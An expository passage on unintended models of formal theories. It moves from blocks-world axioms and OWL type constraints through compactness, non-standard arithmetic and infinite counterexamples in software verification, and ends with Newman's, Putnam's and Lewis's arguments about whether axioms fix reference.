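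Cook and Liu's seven axioms make "above" irreflexive and transitive. If two blocks are both below a third, or both above it, one of the two is above the other. Every tower has a bottom and a top. If x is above y, then x is directly on some block and some block is directly on y. They prove that every sentence true in all finite arrangements of blocks follows from these axioms, and that the finite models are exactly those arrangements. With three blocks, there are again 13 models. Towers of infinitely many blocks also satisfy the axioms, because of a general property of first-order logic.

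This theory defines a tower as a set of blocks that are above or below one another, so "above" cannot hold between separate towers. If "above" held between a and c, they would count as part of one tower, even if the real blocks were at opposite ends of the table.

The smaller vocabulary also limits what an author can require. Cook and Liu prove that no sentence in their language expresses "there is a tower of even height". Adding one predicate, Odd, makes this expressible for finite towers. Under its axioms, every block on the table is Odd, and a block standing on another is Odd exactly when the lower one is not. The author can then require that some top block is not Odd. These axioms determine from the bottom up whether each block in a finite tower is Odd, so the predicate adds no unintended models of its own for such towers.

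### An axiom too many

An author who has spent a long time removing unintended models can also remove intended ones. Suppose someone who has looked only at pictures of towers adds to the finished two-block theory

∃x∃y (Block(x) ∧ Block(y) ∧ On(x, y)),

The axiom "some block is on a block" excludes the state in which both blocks are on the table. The two towers remain, so precision is 2/2 = 1, but coverage, the share of intended models that the theory admits, is only 2/3. Inspecting the remaining models would not reveal the fault, because both are intended. To find it, someone has to check whether the axioms allow each intended state.

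With three blocks, the same axiom excludes one of the 13 states, so coverage rises to 12/13. With a single block, it excludes the only possible state, so the theory has no models. This mistake is easiest to see when the domain shrinks, unlike the missing ban on circles, which showed up only when the domain grew.

An axiom stating that something exists can rule out intended models if the author has considered too few cases. Guizzardi's axiom "there is a father" is true in both of his worlds, but it would rule out a group of people without children, which an author might also want to allow.

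### Type constraints in OWL

The counts so far took it as settled which objects are blocks. In the ontology language OWL, this is usually one of the things a program has to work out, which changes the effect of a type constraint. OWL calls relations *properties*. A *domain* axiom gives the type of whatever fills a property's first place, and a *range* axiom gives the type of whatever fills the second. ("Domain" here has nothing to do with the set of objects in a structure.)

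Suppose the domain of On is Block, and someone enters by mistake that the table t is on block a. An OWL reasoning program infers that t is a block instead of reporting an error. Programmers often expect such axioms to reject bad data, as a type declaration would in many programming languages.

This is ordinary entailment. If Block can apply to any set of objects, it can apply to all three, and then the type constraint excludes none of the 512 extensions of On. To get back to 64, the author has to state that t is a table and that no block is a table. The second statement is a *disjointness axiom*, and with both statements the mistaken entry produces a contradiction. OWL follows an open-world reading, in which a statement may be true even though nobody has entered it, so the program can infer the missing statement "t is a block".

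In the University of Manchester's pizza tutorial, a widely used introduction to OWL, the property hasTopping has the domain Pizza, and the student creates a class IceCream whose members have a fruit topping. If the ontology says that ice cream and pizza are disjoint, the reasoning program reports that nothing can belong to IceCream. Without that axiom, it classifies ice cream as a kind of pizza. Alan Rector and colleagues, who had taught many OWL courses, discussed this use of domain and range axioms in *OWL Pizzas*, their 2004 survey of newcomers' difficulties with the language.

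Range axioms can also exclude too much. Blocks stand on blocks or on tables, so an author might write two range axioms for On, one for Block and one for Table. OWL applies both, so whatever a block stands on must be both a block and a table. If the two classes are disjoint, nothing can be on anything, which excludes all the intended states. The author should have written a single range axiom with the class "Block or Table".

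An axiom that limits how many things an object can be related to can also produce an inference where the author expects an error. Suppose an ontology requires each block to be on at most one thing, and someone enters that a is on b and that a is on c. In OWL two names can refer to the same object, so a reasoner infers that b and c are the same block. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology includes a statement that b and c are different.

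OWL 2 DL does not allow the remedy for circles. An author can declare a property transitive or irreflexive, but not both. This is one of the restrictions that ensure a program can always determine what follows from an ontology. An author can still declare On irreflexive and include it in a transitive Above, but the circle of three blocks remains a model, with every block above itself.

OWL 2 DL also has no axiom for *antisymmetry*, which says that a relation never holds in both directions between two different things. Nor can it state that if two blocks are below the same block, one of them must be above the other, or that a block is Above another only if it is On that block or a third block lies between them. An author who needs these axioms has to write them in a more expressive language, such as first-order logic, and use the OWL version as a weaker copy.

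OWL also cannot express other differences between types and between relations. *The Ontological Level* (Guarino 2009) compares "apple" with "red". Knowing what an apple is lets us tell one apple from another and follow it through time, but knowing what red is doesn't let us do the same for red things. OWL treats both as classes with the same formal status. If all the blocks in a toy box happened to be red, an author could make Red the domain of On, and the program would then infer that any new object standing on something was red.

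For relations, Guarino uses an old example from the computer scientist Bill Woods, a record stating that John's height is six feet and that John hit Mary. One entry describes John and the other reports something he did, but the language treats both as sets of pairs. Guarino wants such distinctions built into the representation language so that authors cannot overlook them. In 2009 he knew of nobody who had studied how much extra computation this would require.

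## What no first-order theory can rule out

First-order logic can express the axioms about "above" that OWL 2 DL cannot. But Cook and Liu's axioms still admit infinitely tall towers, and no further first-order axioms would remove all of these without also excluding some finite towers. Any first-order theory that allows towers of every finite height also allows a tower with a block from which no finite number of steps down leads to the table.

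### An endless tower

This follows from the *compactness theorem*: if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model. The theorem holds because proofs are finite. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic has a complete proof system, meaning that everything a set of sentences entails can be proved from that set. A set with no model entails a contradiction, so a contradiction can be proved from it. That proof uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences have no model either.

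A finite tower is a single stack of n blocks on a table, where n is any positive whole number. The argument about blocks has six steps.

1. Let T be any set of first-order sentences that are true of every finite tower. T may be infinite.
2. Add a name, c, to the signature. For each n, let σₙ be the sentence "c is a block, and no path of n steps down from c ends at a table". For example, σ₂ is Block(c) ∧ ¬∃y∃z (On(c, y) ∧ On(y, z) ∧ Table(z)).
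3. Let T* consist of T and all the sentences σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on. Any finite subset of T* contains only finitely many of the σₙ, so there is a number N larger than all of their subscripts.
4. Take a tower of N blocks and let c name the top one. The only path from c to the table has N steps, so every σₙ in the subset is true. The sentences from T are true as well, by step 1. The subset therefore has a model.
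5. Since this works for every finite subset, T* has a model by the compactness theorem.
6. That model satisfies T. It also satisfies every σₙ, so no finite number of steps down leads from c to a table.

The proof would still hold if the author added to T all the axioms for Above and axioms ruling out circles of every length.

One such tower has blocks numbered as follows, from bottom to top:

table, 1, 2, 3, …  …, −3, −2, −1.

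An infinite tower can have blocks numbered 1, 2, 3, … up from the table and −1, −2, −3, … down from the top. Block 1 stands on the table, and every other block stands on the block numbered one lower. Someone climbing down from the top passes −2, −3, −4 and so on, and never reaches block 3. As in a finite tower, each block is on exactly one thing, and each block except the top one has a block on it. A first-order sentence with k quantifiers cannot distinguish this tower from a finite one whose height is well above 2ᵏ, so every first-order sentence true of all finite towers is also true of this one.

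### Non-standard numbers

The Peano axioms, the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers, also have unintended models. We can show this by adding a name c and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite set of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By compactness, some model satisfies the axioms and all the new sentences together, and in that model c is larger than every ordinary number. Thoralf Skolem published the first constructions of such *non-standard models* in 1934.

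A non-standard model of arithmetic begins with the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also contains a number c larger than all of them. Every non-standard number has a non-standard predecessor and successor, so c lies in a segment that runs endlessly in both directions, like the integers. The number 2c lies in a later segment, and between any two segments there is another.

Peano's axioms include induction, but in first-order form it does not exclude c. By induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Since 0 is an ordinary number, and n + 1 is ordinary whenever n is, induction on this property would prove that c is ordinary. But first-order induction has one axiom for each property that a formula can express, and no formula expresses being an ordinary number.

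### Models of every infinite size

The *Löwenheim–Skolem theorems* concern the size of models. Suppose a theory in a signature with finitely or countably many symbols has an infinite model. (A set is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.) The downward theorem then gives a countable model, and the upward theorem gives a model of every larger infinite size. The upward theorem follows from compactness. The proof adds as many new names as the desired size requires, with sentences stating that they all refer to different objects. Any finite subset of the resulting sentences is true in the original model once the new names in it are assigned to different objects.

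A theory is *categorical* if all its models are isomorphic. No first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical, because such a theory also has infinite models of other sizes, and isomorphic structures have the same number of objects. For example, a theory of the real numbers has a countable model, although the real numbers are uncountable. A theory of a single tower that rises forever has a model with uncountably many blocks. Only countably many of those blocks can be a finite number of steps above the table, so the rest are unreachable.

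The axioms of set theory entail that some sets are uncountable, yet if the axioms have any model, they have a countable one. Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. A set is uncountable within a model if the model contains no numbering of its members, even if such a numbering exists outside the model. Hilary Putnam later used the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems to argue that theories do not fix what their words refer to.

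A specification's author may not care how large a model is, and some theories have only one model of a given size up to isomorphism. For instance, every countable linear ordering that has no first or last member, and has another member between any two, is isomorphic to the rational numbers in their usual order. But arithmetic has non-standard models even among the countable ones.

### Models that agree and models that disagree

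Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 gives another reason why Peano's axioms have non-standard models. If the axioms are consistent, there is a sentence G that is true of the ordinary numbers but has neither a proof nor a disproof. Because G has no proof, it is false in some model, by the completeness theorem. Adding G as an axiom excludes that model, but the new theory has an undecided sentence of its own, as does every consistent extension whose axioms a program can list.

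By compactness, even *true arithmetic*, the set of all first-order sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers, has non-standard models. Because this theory leaves no sentence undecided, those models agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence, so no additional axiom could exclude them.

An unintended model that satisfies exactly the same first-order sentences as the intended structure never prevents a program from drawing a correct conclusion in that language. Cook and Liu's theory admits models with endless towers, but they are harmless in the same way, because the axioms still entail every sentence true of all finite arrangements.

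The gap can become harmful when the author adds vocabulary. Suppose some blocks may be red, subject to two rules: a red block never stands on a table, and any block directly under a red block is also red. In a finite tower no block can be red, because the colour would have to continue down to the bottom block, which stands on a table. But in the endless tower, all the blocks with negative numbers can be red and the others plain. Both rules hold, so "no block is red" does not follow from Cook and Liu's axioms and the two rules. One more axiom repairs this by requiring that if any block is red, some red block does not stand on a red block. The endless tower remains a model, but only if none of its blocks are red.

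### When the number of objects has a limit

Despite these theorems, an author can describe a single finite structure exactly, and one first-order sentence is enough if the signature is finite. For a tower of two blocks, the sentence states that there are exactly three objects, x, y and z, that x and y are blocks and not tables, that z is a table and not a block, that x is on y and y is on z, and that On holds for none of the other seven pairs. Every model of this sentence is isomorphic to the tower.

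An author can also join several such descriptions with "or". With at most one block on any block, three blocks can form three shapes: a tower of three, a tower of two beside a single block, or three single blocks. Ten blocks can form 42 shapes and a hundred blocks can form 190,569,292, so this method is impractical for large numbers of blocks. A shorter method is to add "there are at most a hundred blocks" to the axioms for Above from the three-block example, because those axioms have only the intended models for any finite number of blocks.

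The theorems matter when the author wants no upper limit on size, or when the intended structure is infinite. A real computer has finite memory, but engineers usually want to prove a program correct for inputs of any size.

### Second-order logic

*Second-order logic* adds variables for sets and relations. With a set variable X, the author can require every tower to end at the table:

∀X (∃x X(x) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → Block(x)) → ∃x (X(x) ∧ ∀y (On(x, y) → ¬X(y)))).

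The axiom requires every non-empty set of blocks to contain a block that does not stand on a member of that set. Suppose each block must also stand on exactly one thing, either a block or a table. For any block c, let X be the set of c and all blocks reachable from it in finitely many steps down. By the axiom, some block in X does not stand on a member of X. It can't stand on a block outside X either, because that block would be one more step down from c and therefore in X. So it stands on a table, which can be reached from c in finitely many steps.

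This single axiom also excludes the circles, because if a, b and c stand on one another in a circle, each member of the set {a, b, c} stands on another member.

Second-order logic can describe the natural numbers. In 1888 Richard Dedekind gave conditions for zero and the successor operation, which takes each number to the next: zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and any set that contains zero and the successor of each of its members contains every number. He proved that all structures satisfying these conditions are isomorphic. To see why, take two such structures and match their zeros, then the successors of their zeros, and so on. The set of numbers in the first structure that have a partner contains zero and the successor of each member, so by the third condition it contains every number. The same is true of the second structure, and the first two conditions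 ensure that no number has two partners.

Second-order logic, however, has no complete proof system. If it had one, a program could list everything that follows from Dedekind's conditions, with addition and multiplication defined in terms of successor. Because the conditions are categorical, for each arithmetical sentence they entail either it or its negation. The program would eventually list one of the two, showing whether the sentence is true. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out. Mathematicians can still use second-order proof rules, but any sound set of rules whose proofs a program can check leaves some consequences unprovable.

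Leon Henkin showed in 1950 that a different semantics restores completeness. In a *Henkin model*, X ranges over a chosen collection of sets, which must include every set that a formula defines but need not include all subsets of the domain. Compactness and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems hold again, so non-standard models are possible again. A Henkin model can satisfy the second-order axiom about blocks and still contain a block with an endless descent below it. The set of blocks on that descent has no lowest member, but it is missing from the collection, so the axiom does not apply to it.

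### Does the remedy assume what it explains?

Dedekind's theorem requires "every set" to mean every subset of the domain. A sceptic can ask how an author conveys this, since a reader who used Henkin's semantics would accept the same axioms and proofs. Explaining "every subset" in first-order set theory doesn't help, because that theory has unintended models too. Instead of explaining "finitely many", the author now has to explain "every set", which is no easier.

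One reply is that first-order logicians also take finiteness for granted, since a formula is a finite string of symbols and a proof is a finite list of formulas. This is a fair point against a sceptic who accepts first-order logic without question, but it suggests that people already understand "finite" rather than that second-order logic explains it to them.

A more elaborate reply uses *internal categoricity*, a version of Dedekind's theorem that does not mention models. It is a single second-order sentence saying that if two systems both satisfy Dedekind's conditions, some one-to-one correspondence between them preserves zero and successor. The usual proof rules are enough to derive it, so it is also true in every Henkin model. The philosopher Charles Parsons defended a related argument that two speakers can prove their numbers match if each accepts induction for properties stated in the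 other's vocabulary.

The objection is that the theorem compares only systems within one Henkin model. If that model is non-standard, the two speakers agree, but both have non-standard numbers. Tim Button and Sean Walsh answer that the sceptic cannot state this worry without using the distinction between standard and non-standard models, and so must already understand it. That may be a good answer to the sceptic, but it does not give someone writing a specification a way to convey the distinction to a program.

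Other philosophers have appealed to a theorem that Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959. He showed that no program can compute addition or multiplication in a countable non-standard model of Peano's axioms, however one labels its elements with ordinary natural numbers. Since people add by following a procedure, one might say that they mean the model in which addition is computable, which is the standard one. But a computation has to stop after finitely many steps, so a sceptic who questions what "finitely many" means will also question what "computable" means.

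Tennenbaum's theorem would not help rule out the endless tower of blocks described above, because a short program can determine which block stands on which by comparing their numbers.

The dispute doesn't affect a program that reasons by fixed rules, because the program proves the same theorems whichever semantics its author intends. In practice, its users need to know which proofs fail because of infinite models and which extra axioms would make them succeed.

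### Infinite counterexamples in program verification

Engineers who verify software often translate the claim that a system is correct into first-order logic. A program called a *solver* then looks for a model of the negated claim. If no model exists, the claim is proved. A finite model usually shows the engineer how the system could fail. But some negated claims have only infinite models, which don't correspond to anything that could happen in a real system. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) reports that the solver then usually runs out of time or returns "unknown". The paper's remedy was to generate finite models of increasing size, from which a user could guess that an infinite one existed.

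Elad, Padon and Shoham (2023), in *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack*, found a way to construct the infinite models themselves. Their main example is an imaginary "Echo Machine" that works in numbered rounds. In the starting round it reads a value and outputs it, and in later rounds it may repeat a value from an earlier round. The claim to verify is that all its outputs are the same.

The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. This one is that all outputs so far are the same and that any value output after the starting round was also output in some earlier round. If rounds are natural numbers, one can trace any output back to the starting round. But the solvers could not handle a version with numbers, so Elad and colleagues described the rounds only as a linear order with a first member.

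Those axioms allow infinitely many rounds that descend towards the starting round without reaching it. Suppose the machine has output 1 in all of them and nothing in the starting round. The invariant holds because each output has an earlier one to justify it. The machine can now read 0 and output it in the starting round, after which its outputs differ. These rounds play the same role as the red blocks in the endless tower, and the repair is also the same. We add an axiom that if the machine outputs a value in any round, there is an earliest round in which it does so. This is the second-order axiom about sets, restricted to the one kind of set that the proof needs, and with it ordinary solvers complete the proof.

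To find such models automatically, Elad and colleagues describe them with *symbolic structures*. An ordinary node stands for one object, and a summary node stands for a set of objects labelled with integers. In the Echo Machine's counterexample, an ordinary node stands for the starting round and a summary node stands for the other rounds, labelled 0, −1, −2 and so on. Formulas about integers define the relations between objects. For example, round x comes before round y if x < y. Because these formulas use addition and comparison but never multiply two variables, an algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true. A solver can therefore check the infinite model by checking a formula about integers.

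Their tool, FEST, searches families of symbolic structures with a limited number of nodes and a short list of permitted formulas. They tested it on 21 problems, eight about protocols for networks of computers and 13 about linked lists, in which each item in memory points to the next.

| Tool | Infinite models found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FEST | 21 of 21 | 0.06 to 133 seconds on average per problem |
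| Z3, cvc5 and Vampire | 0 of 21 | no answer within ten minutes, or "unknown" |

Elad and colleagues chose problems they expected to have infinite models, and for 12 of the list problems they removed induction axioms that earlier researchers had added by hand. The test therefore shows that the method works on such cases, but not how often they occur. The method can also fail, because some satisfiable formulas have no symbolic model. Elad and colleagues proved that the search always gives an answer for a restricted class of formulas, but only two of the 21 problems belong to it.

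FEST also found a model of four simple axioms for addition, without induction, in which x + y can differ from y + x. The method could not produce a non-standard model of all of Peano's axioms, because addition in a symbolic structure is computable, and Tennenbaum's theorem rules out computable addition in any countable non-standard model of those axioms.

### From counterexamples to axioms

An engineer who sees an infinite counterexample still has to work out which axiom is missing. Elad and Shoham (2024) automated this step in *Axe 'Em*. Their program looks for a summary node whose objects form an endless descent, and then for a formula that describes those objects. It adds the axiom that if anything satisfies the formula, there is a first thing that does. In a simplified version of Paxos, a widely used protocol by which computers agree on a value, two such axioms were enough to complete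 the proof. Elad and Shoham report successful verification on a suite of 20 examples.

They also prove that, for the restricted class of formulas, a finite set of these axioms, computed from the formula, is always sufficient. The formula together with the axioms has a model exactly when the formula has a model without endless descents. The axioms do not remove every model with an endless descent, but if any model remains, there is also one without such a descent. That is enough for verification, where the engineer only needs to know whether a genuine counterexample exists. The number of axioms can grow exponentially, so the program adds them a few at a time.

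*Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) also adds induction axioms for this purpose. It uses them to prove that something eventually happens, for example in protocols by Edsger Dijkstra.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Elad, Murali and Shoham, 2025) studies separation logic, which engineers use to reason about data in a computer's memory. In this logic, a definition might state that a list leads from x to y if x and y are the same place, or if x points to a place from which a list leads to y. Whoever writes this definition means that finitely many pointers lead from x to y. But many proof tools only replace "list" with its definition as often as they need to, so their reasoning must also hold for an endless chain of pointers that never reaches y but in which every place counts as the start of a list to y.

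Elad and colleagues call such cases "rogue models" and define a weaker logic that includes them. They prove that these tools can never establish a claim that is false in a rogue model, even if it is true of all real memory. Conversely, if a tool tries every replacement and still cannot prove a claim without quantifiers or data such as numbers, that claim is false in some rogue model. The weaker logic relates to separation logic much as Henkin's semantics relates to full second-order logic. A prototype found rogue models for many of the claims in a collection of more than 700 problems.

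A descending chain labelled with integers fits branching data poorly. *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (2026) extends symbolic structures so that strings can label the objects. One string comes before another if the second begins with the first, which gives an order suited to trees and to lists that share some of their items. The paper identifies further classes of formulas for which a program can always determine whether a model exists.

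Engineers can sometimes avoid infinite counterexamples by writing the specification in a fragment of first-order logic where every formula that has a model has a finite one. Researchers verified Paxos this way in 2017, but they had to rewrite both the protocol's description and its invariant by hand. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (2024) instead uses a proof that a smaller system can simulate each larger one. The proof is by induction on the number of objects, so it applies only to finite systems. For each reduction in size, the solver has to check only ordinary first-order conditions.

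## Why axioms do not fix what the words refer to

An author can sometimes close all the gaps described so far. For a tower of two blocks, a single categorical sentence is enough. But a categorical theory settles only how its objects are related, so anyone can make another model by substituting different objects related in the same way.

### Copying a model

Start with any model, and let f be a function that pairs the members of its domain one to one with the members of another set, leaving nothing in either set unpaired. To build the copy, carry every relation across. For a predicate P with n places,

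(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) is in P's new extension exactly when (x₁, …, xₙ) is in its old one.

A name that referred to x now refers to f(x).

Every sentence has the same truth value in the copy as in the original. For the simplest formulas, such as On(x, y), this follows from how we built the copy. The truth of a formula built with "not", "and" or "if … then" depends only on the truth of its parts. For "there is an x such that …", any object d that makes the statement true in the original gives an object f(d) that makes it true in the copy. The reverse also holds, because every object in the copy is f(d) for some d in the original. The argument also covers second-order logic, because f pairs every set of objects in the original with a set in the copy.

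Let f map block a to Ann, block b to Ben, and the table t to the board of a small company. Block then applies to the employees, Table applies to the board, and On means "reports to".

| Symbol | Tower | Company | Scrambled tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | {a, b} | {Ann, Ben} | {b, t} |
| Table | {t} | {the board} | {a} |
| On | (a, b), (b, t) | (Ann, Ben), (Ben, the board) | (b, t), (t, a) |

The sentence describing the tower is true in all three columns. The axioms for Above also hold in the company if Above means "answers to, directly or through others". Ann, the most junior person, then takes the place of the top block.

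The last column uses the original three objects but rearranges them, taking a to b, b to t and t to a. In that column, On is just a list of two pairs that no English word describes. Three objects can be rearranged in 3! = 6 ways, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and each gives a different interpretation that makes the sentence true.

Adding vocabulary does not help. If the author adds Heavier, we can interpret it in the company as the set of pairs of employees that correspond to pairs of blocks in which the first is heavier, regardless of what Ann and Ben weigh. Guarino considers every possible arrangement of the blocks, but this does not help either. If we apply the same permutation of the objects to the extensions of all the symbols in every possible world, each sentence remains true in exactly the same worlds.

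The philosopher Hilary Putnam made such rearrangements famous. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives an example in which "cat" refers to cherries instead of cats. If the references of all the other words change to match, nobody could detect the difference by checking which sentences are true.

### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell faced a version of this problem in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He held that we know the qualities of our perceptions, but only the structure of the things outside us that cause them. If we hear notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes are ordered by some property, but we cannot know what that property is.

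The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained "same structure" with a map of a group of people. Each dot stands for a person, and a line joins two dots when those two people know each other. The map has the same structure as the people and their acquaintance, although dots and lines are nothing like people.

His objection was that Russell's claim about the world has the form "there is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R". Russell counted any set of pairs as a relation. Given the right number of objects, some set of pairs always gives them structure W, so the only information in the claim is how many objects there are.

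If we replace the three symbols in the tower's defining sentence with variables, we get the sentence "there are properties B and T and a relation R such that exactly three objects exist, two of them are B and not T, and so on". This is true of any three objects, including three coins, so it amounts to "there are exactly three objects". It is also true of two blocks lying side by side on a table, where there is no tower.

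Russell might have answered that only "real" relations count, not "fictitious" ones defined by listing pairs. Newman showed that this restriction is easy to get around. Suppose the pattern links one of four events to each of the other three. If we name the first a and the others α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" produces the pattern without listing pairs. We would have to exclude this relation as trivial and require an "important" one. But if we know only which objects the relations link, we cannot compare their importance. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

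Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. Statements about its structure would then be informative. But Russell could no longer claim that we know only structure, and critics could ask why we should not know other qualities directly too.

*Newman's Objection* can be read in more than one way, according to *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*. If every non-logical symbol becomes a variable, we know only how many objects there are, as Newman said. But if Russell meant that we know a structure up to isomorphism, we know a good deal about how objects are related, though not which objects they are. The blocks author also has this second kind of knowledge if On already has a meaning, because learning that this particular relation forms a chain rules out two blocks side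 by side.

### Putnam's argument about ideal theories

Putnam applied the same idea to the whole of science. He argued against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every possible test, might be false, because truth does not depend on what people could find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* lists his argument's assumptions: the ideal theory can be written in first-order logic, it is consistent, the world is infinite, and the theory includes that claim.

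1. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model, by the completeness theorem.
2. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, it has a model with exactly as many objects as the world.
3. Pair the objects in that model with the things in the world and carry the relations across. The result is an interpretation of the theory in the world itself, under which every sentence is true.

This interpretation might conflict with what people see, so Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, kept the observations fixed. He assumed a set of observable things and events, and a record of which observational words, such as "red" and "touches", truly apply to them. Because the ideal theory agrees with this record, one can build a model that contains those same things and events and applies the observational words to them correctly, while the interpretation of the other words can still vary.

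Suppose that anyone can check On, Block and Table by looking, and that the theory adds that exactly one block is Flawed, where a flaw is something no test could detect. Since a is a block, interpreting Flawed as the set {a} makes the theory true, whatever the blocks are like inside.

If an interpretation only has to agree with theory and observation to be intended, these interpretations are intended too. The ideal theory is then true under all of them, so it cannot be false. PhilPapers describes Putnam's argument as a *reductio* meant to count against metaphysical realism, with radical indeterminacy as the absurd result. Putnam did not himself conclude that words refer to nothing in particular.

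Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, simplified the argument. Suppose the correct interpretation of our words is whichever one makes our total theory true. Any world with enough things in it can satisfy any consistent theory, so our theory is bound to be true. This version needs only isomorphic copies, not the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, and the theory need not be ideal. Lewis compared the result to a joke about a man who dismisses a counterexample because he intended his words to have no counterexamples. He credited Newman with anticipating the argument.

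### Causes as a constraint

Lewis thought the conclusion was plainly false and inferred that something besides our theory must constrain reference. Many philosophers propose that causes provide this constraint. People learned the word "block" through dealings with blocks, and no similar history connects the word with Ann and Ben.

Putnam had helped develop causal theories of reference, but in 1980 he pointed out that he and Saul Kripke had described how speakers pass a reference on to others without explaining how anyone could single out the thing in the first place. In later versions, a word refers to the main source of the beliefs people express with it. But most people's beliefs about electrons probably come from textbooks, so "electron" would refer to textbooks.

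Putnam's general answer was that a causal theory is "just more theory". Suppose the author adds the sentence "Block applies to the things that cause people to say 'block'". A copy of the model reinterprets the word "cause" in this sentence along with all the other words. According to *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam had once thought that causality anchored language to reality, but he now treated it as just another relation.

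Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. The proposal is that an interpretation must fit the causal facts, whether or not anyone has written a sentence about them. For example, writing "camera 3 faces the blocks" in a warehouse's specification adds a sentence that has many interpretations, while turning camera 3 towards the blocks changes which objects affect the warehouse's records.

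The reply does not defeat a determined sceptic, who can always ask what the words "camera" and "faces" refer to in the explanation. Lewis granted that the sceptic wins under the usual rules of debate, but he denied that this shows anything about reference. He seems right. But if a causal link fixes what a word refers to, that link is outside the specification, and adding sentences to the specification cannot replace it.

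### Natural properties as a constraint

Lewis himself doubted that causes always determine what a word refers to. He favoured G. H. Merrill's proposal that some things and classes are more *eligible* than others to be what a word refers to, because they follow real similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, and both are far more eligible than a random assortment. A single object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate but still a possible one, since Lewis referred to it in giving the example.

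On this view, physics discovers the most eligible properties, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less eligible because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, and random collections are less eligible still because they need a much longer chain. The correct interpretation best balances making the theory true with choosing eligible referents. A theory can therefore be false if the only interpretations that would make it true use referents that are not eligible enough.

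Putnam called such talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) said more soberly that it requires believing that classes exist and that nature divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Newman had rejected a similar idea as absurd when he discussed "important" relations. Lewis answered that anyone who takes physics at face value already holds this belief, because physics claims to discover which properties are fundamental.

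Lewis discussed words because Putnam did, but he would have preferred to explain what thoughts are about before turning to language. He expected the same problem to arise for thoughts. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds a tension between Lewis's refusal to explain thought through language and his idea that the right interpretation of a total theory is the one that comes closest to making it true.

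Even if natural properties constrain reference, they exclude only some of the readings in the table. The scrambled tower is a poor candidate because one block and the table have less in common than two similar cubes, and its version of On is only a list of pairs. The company is harder to exclude because "employee" and "reports to" are ordinary notions. Defining them in physical terms may take a longer chain of definitions than defining "block" and "on", but Lewis gives no exact way to weigh this against other considerations. If the two blocks are alike and the author adds names for them, eligibility cannot determine which name belongs to which block, so someone has to point at a block or label it.

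### Chairs, tables and doors

Ontology engineers face the problem on a smaller scale, because they can rely on English while they define a few new terms. Barton, Fabry and Ethier (2024), in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, give an ontology with two definitions:

- a chair is anything in which a chair function inheres;
- a chair function is a function that inheres in a chair.

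"Function" and "inheres in" are undefined. Even if everyone agrees on what they mean, the definitions that use them are also true if "chair" means table and "chair function" means table function, or if they mean door and door function.

Suppose a room contains a chair, a table and a door, each with one function of its own. Then "chair" can apply to any selection of the three, including none or all of them, as long as "chair function" applies to the matching functions. This gives 2³ = 8 readings. The axiom "there is exactly one chair" leaves three. No further axiom in this vocabulary can distinguish between them, because swapping the chair and its function with the table and its function leaves "function" and "inheres in" unchanged.

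The author could add a predicate for having a seat and require it of chairs. This works if readers already know what the predicate means. If they have only the axioms, the new predicate can apply to doors as easily as "chair" can. Barton and colleagues accept that a more intricate theory is harder to map onto the wrong part of the world, but say it is always possible in principle.

They also cite a special case from a 2012 paper by Garbacz, in which a theory is so symmetric in two terms that exchanging their referents always gives another model. If the blocks theory contains only the axiom that every block is either Red or Blue and none is both, exchanging the two colours gives another model. Adding the axiom "no red block stands on a blue block" breaks the symmetry. If some blue block stands on a red one, exchanging the colours makes this axiom false, but the axiom still does not specify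 what red looks like.

As a remedy, Barton and colleagues recommend connecting the formal terms to ordinary language with definitions, much as Neuhaus makes annotations part of an ontology. A comment defining a chair as a piece of furniture with a back, made for one person to sit on, stops an English reader from taking the term to mean doors. Lewis thought new words usually acquire a reference in this way. For example, a detective who already speaks English can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders.

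Barton and colleagues say that definitions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because ordinary language has the same weakness. In a well-known example they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "Gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, a part of it, its history, or a suggestion to eat it. People can ask further questions, but the questions and answers are also open to interpretation. So two users who accept all the same statements can never be certain that they refer to the same things.

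That is true, but certainty is a high standard. No English reader who sees the label "chair" will think it refers to doors. In practice, disagreements are more like another of the paper's examples, in which John counts a nightstand as a table and Mary does not. A better definition or a picture can settle many such cases, and engineers can look for the rest by asking several people to classify the same objects.

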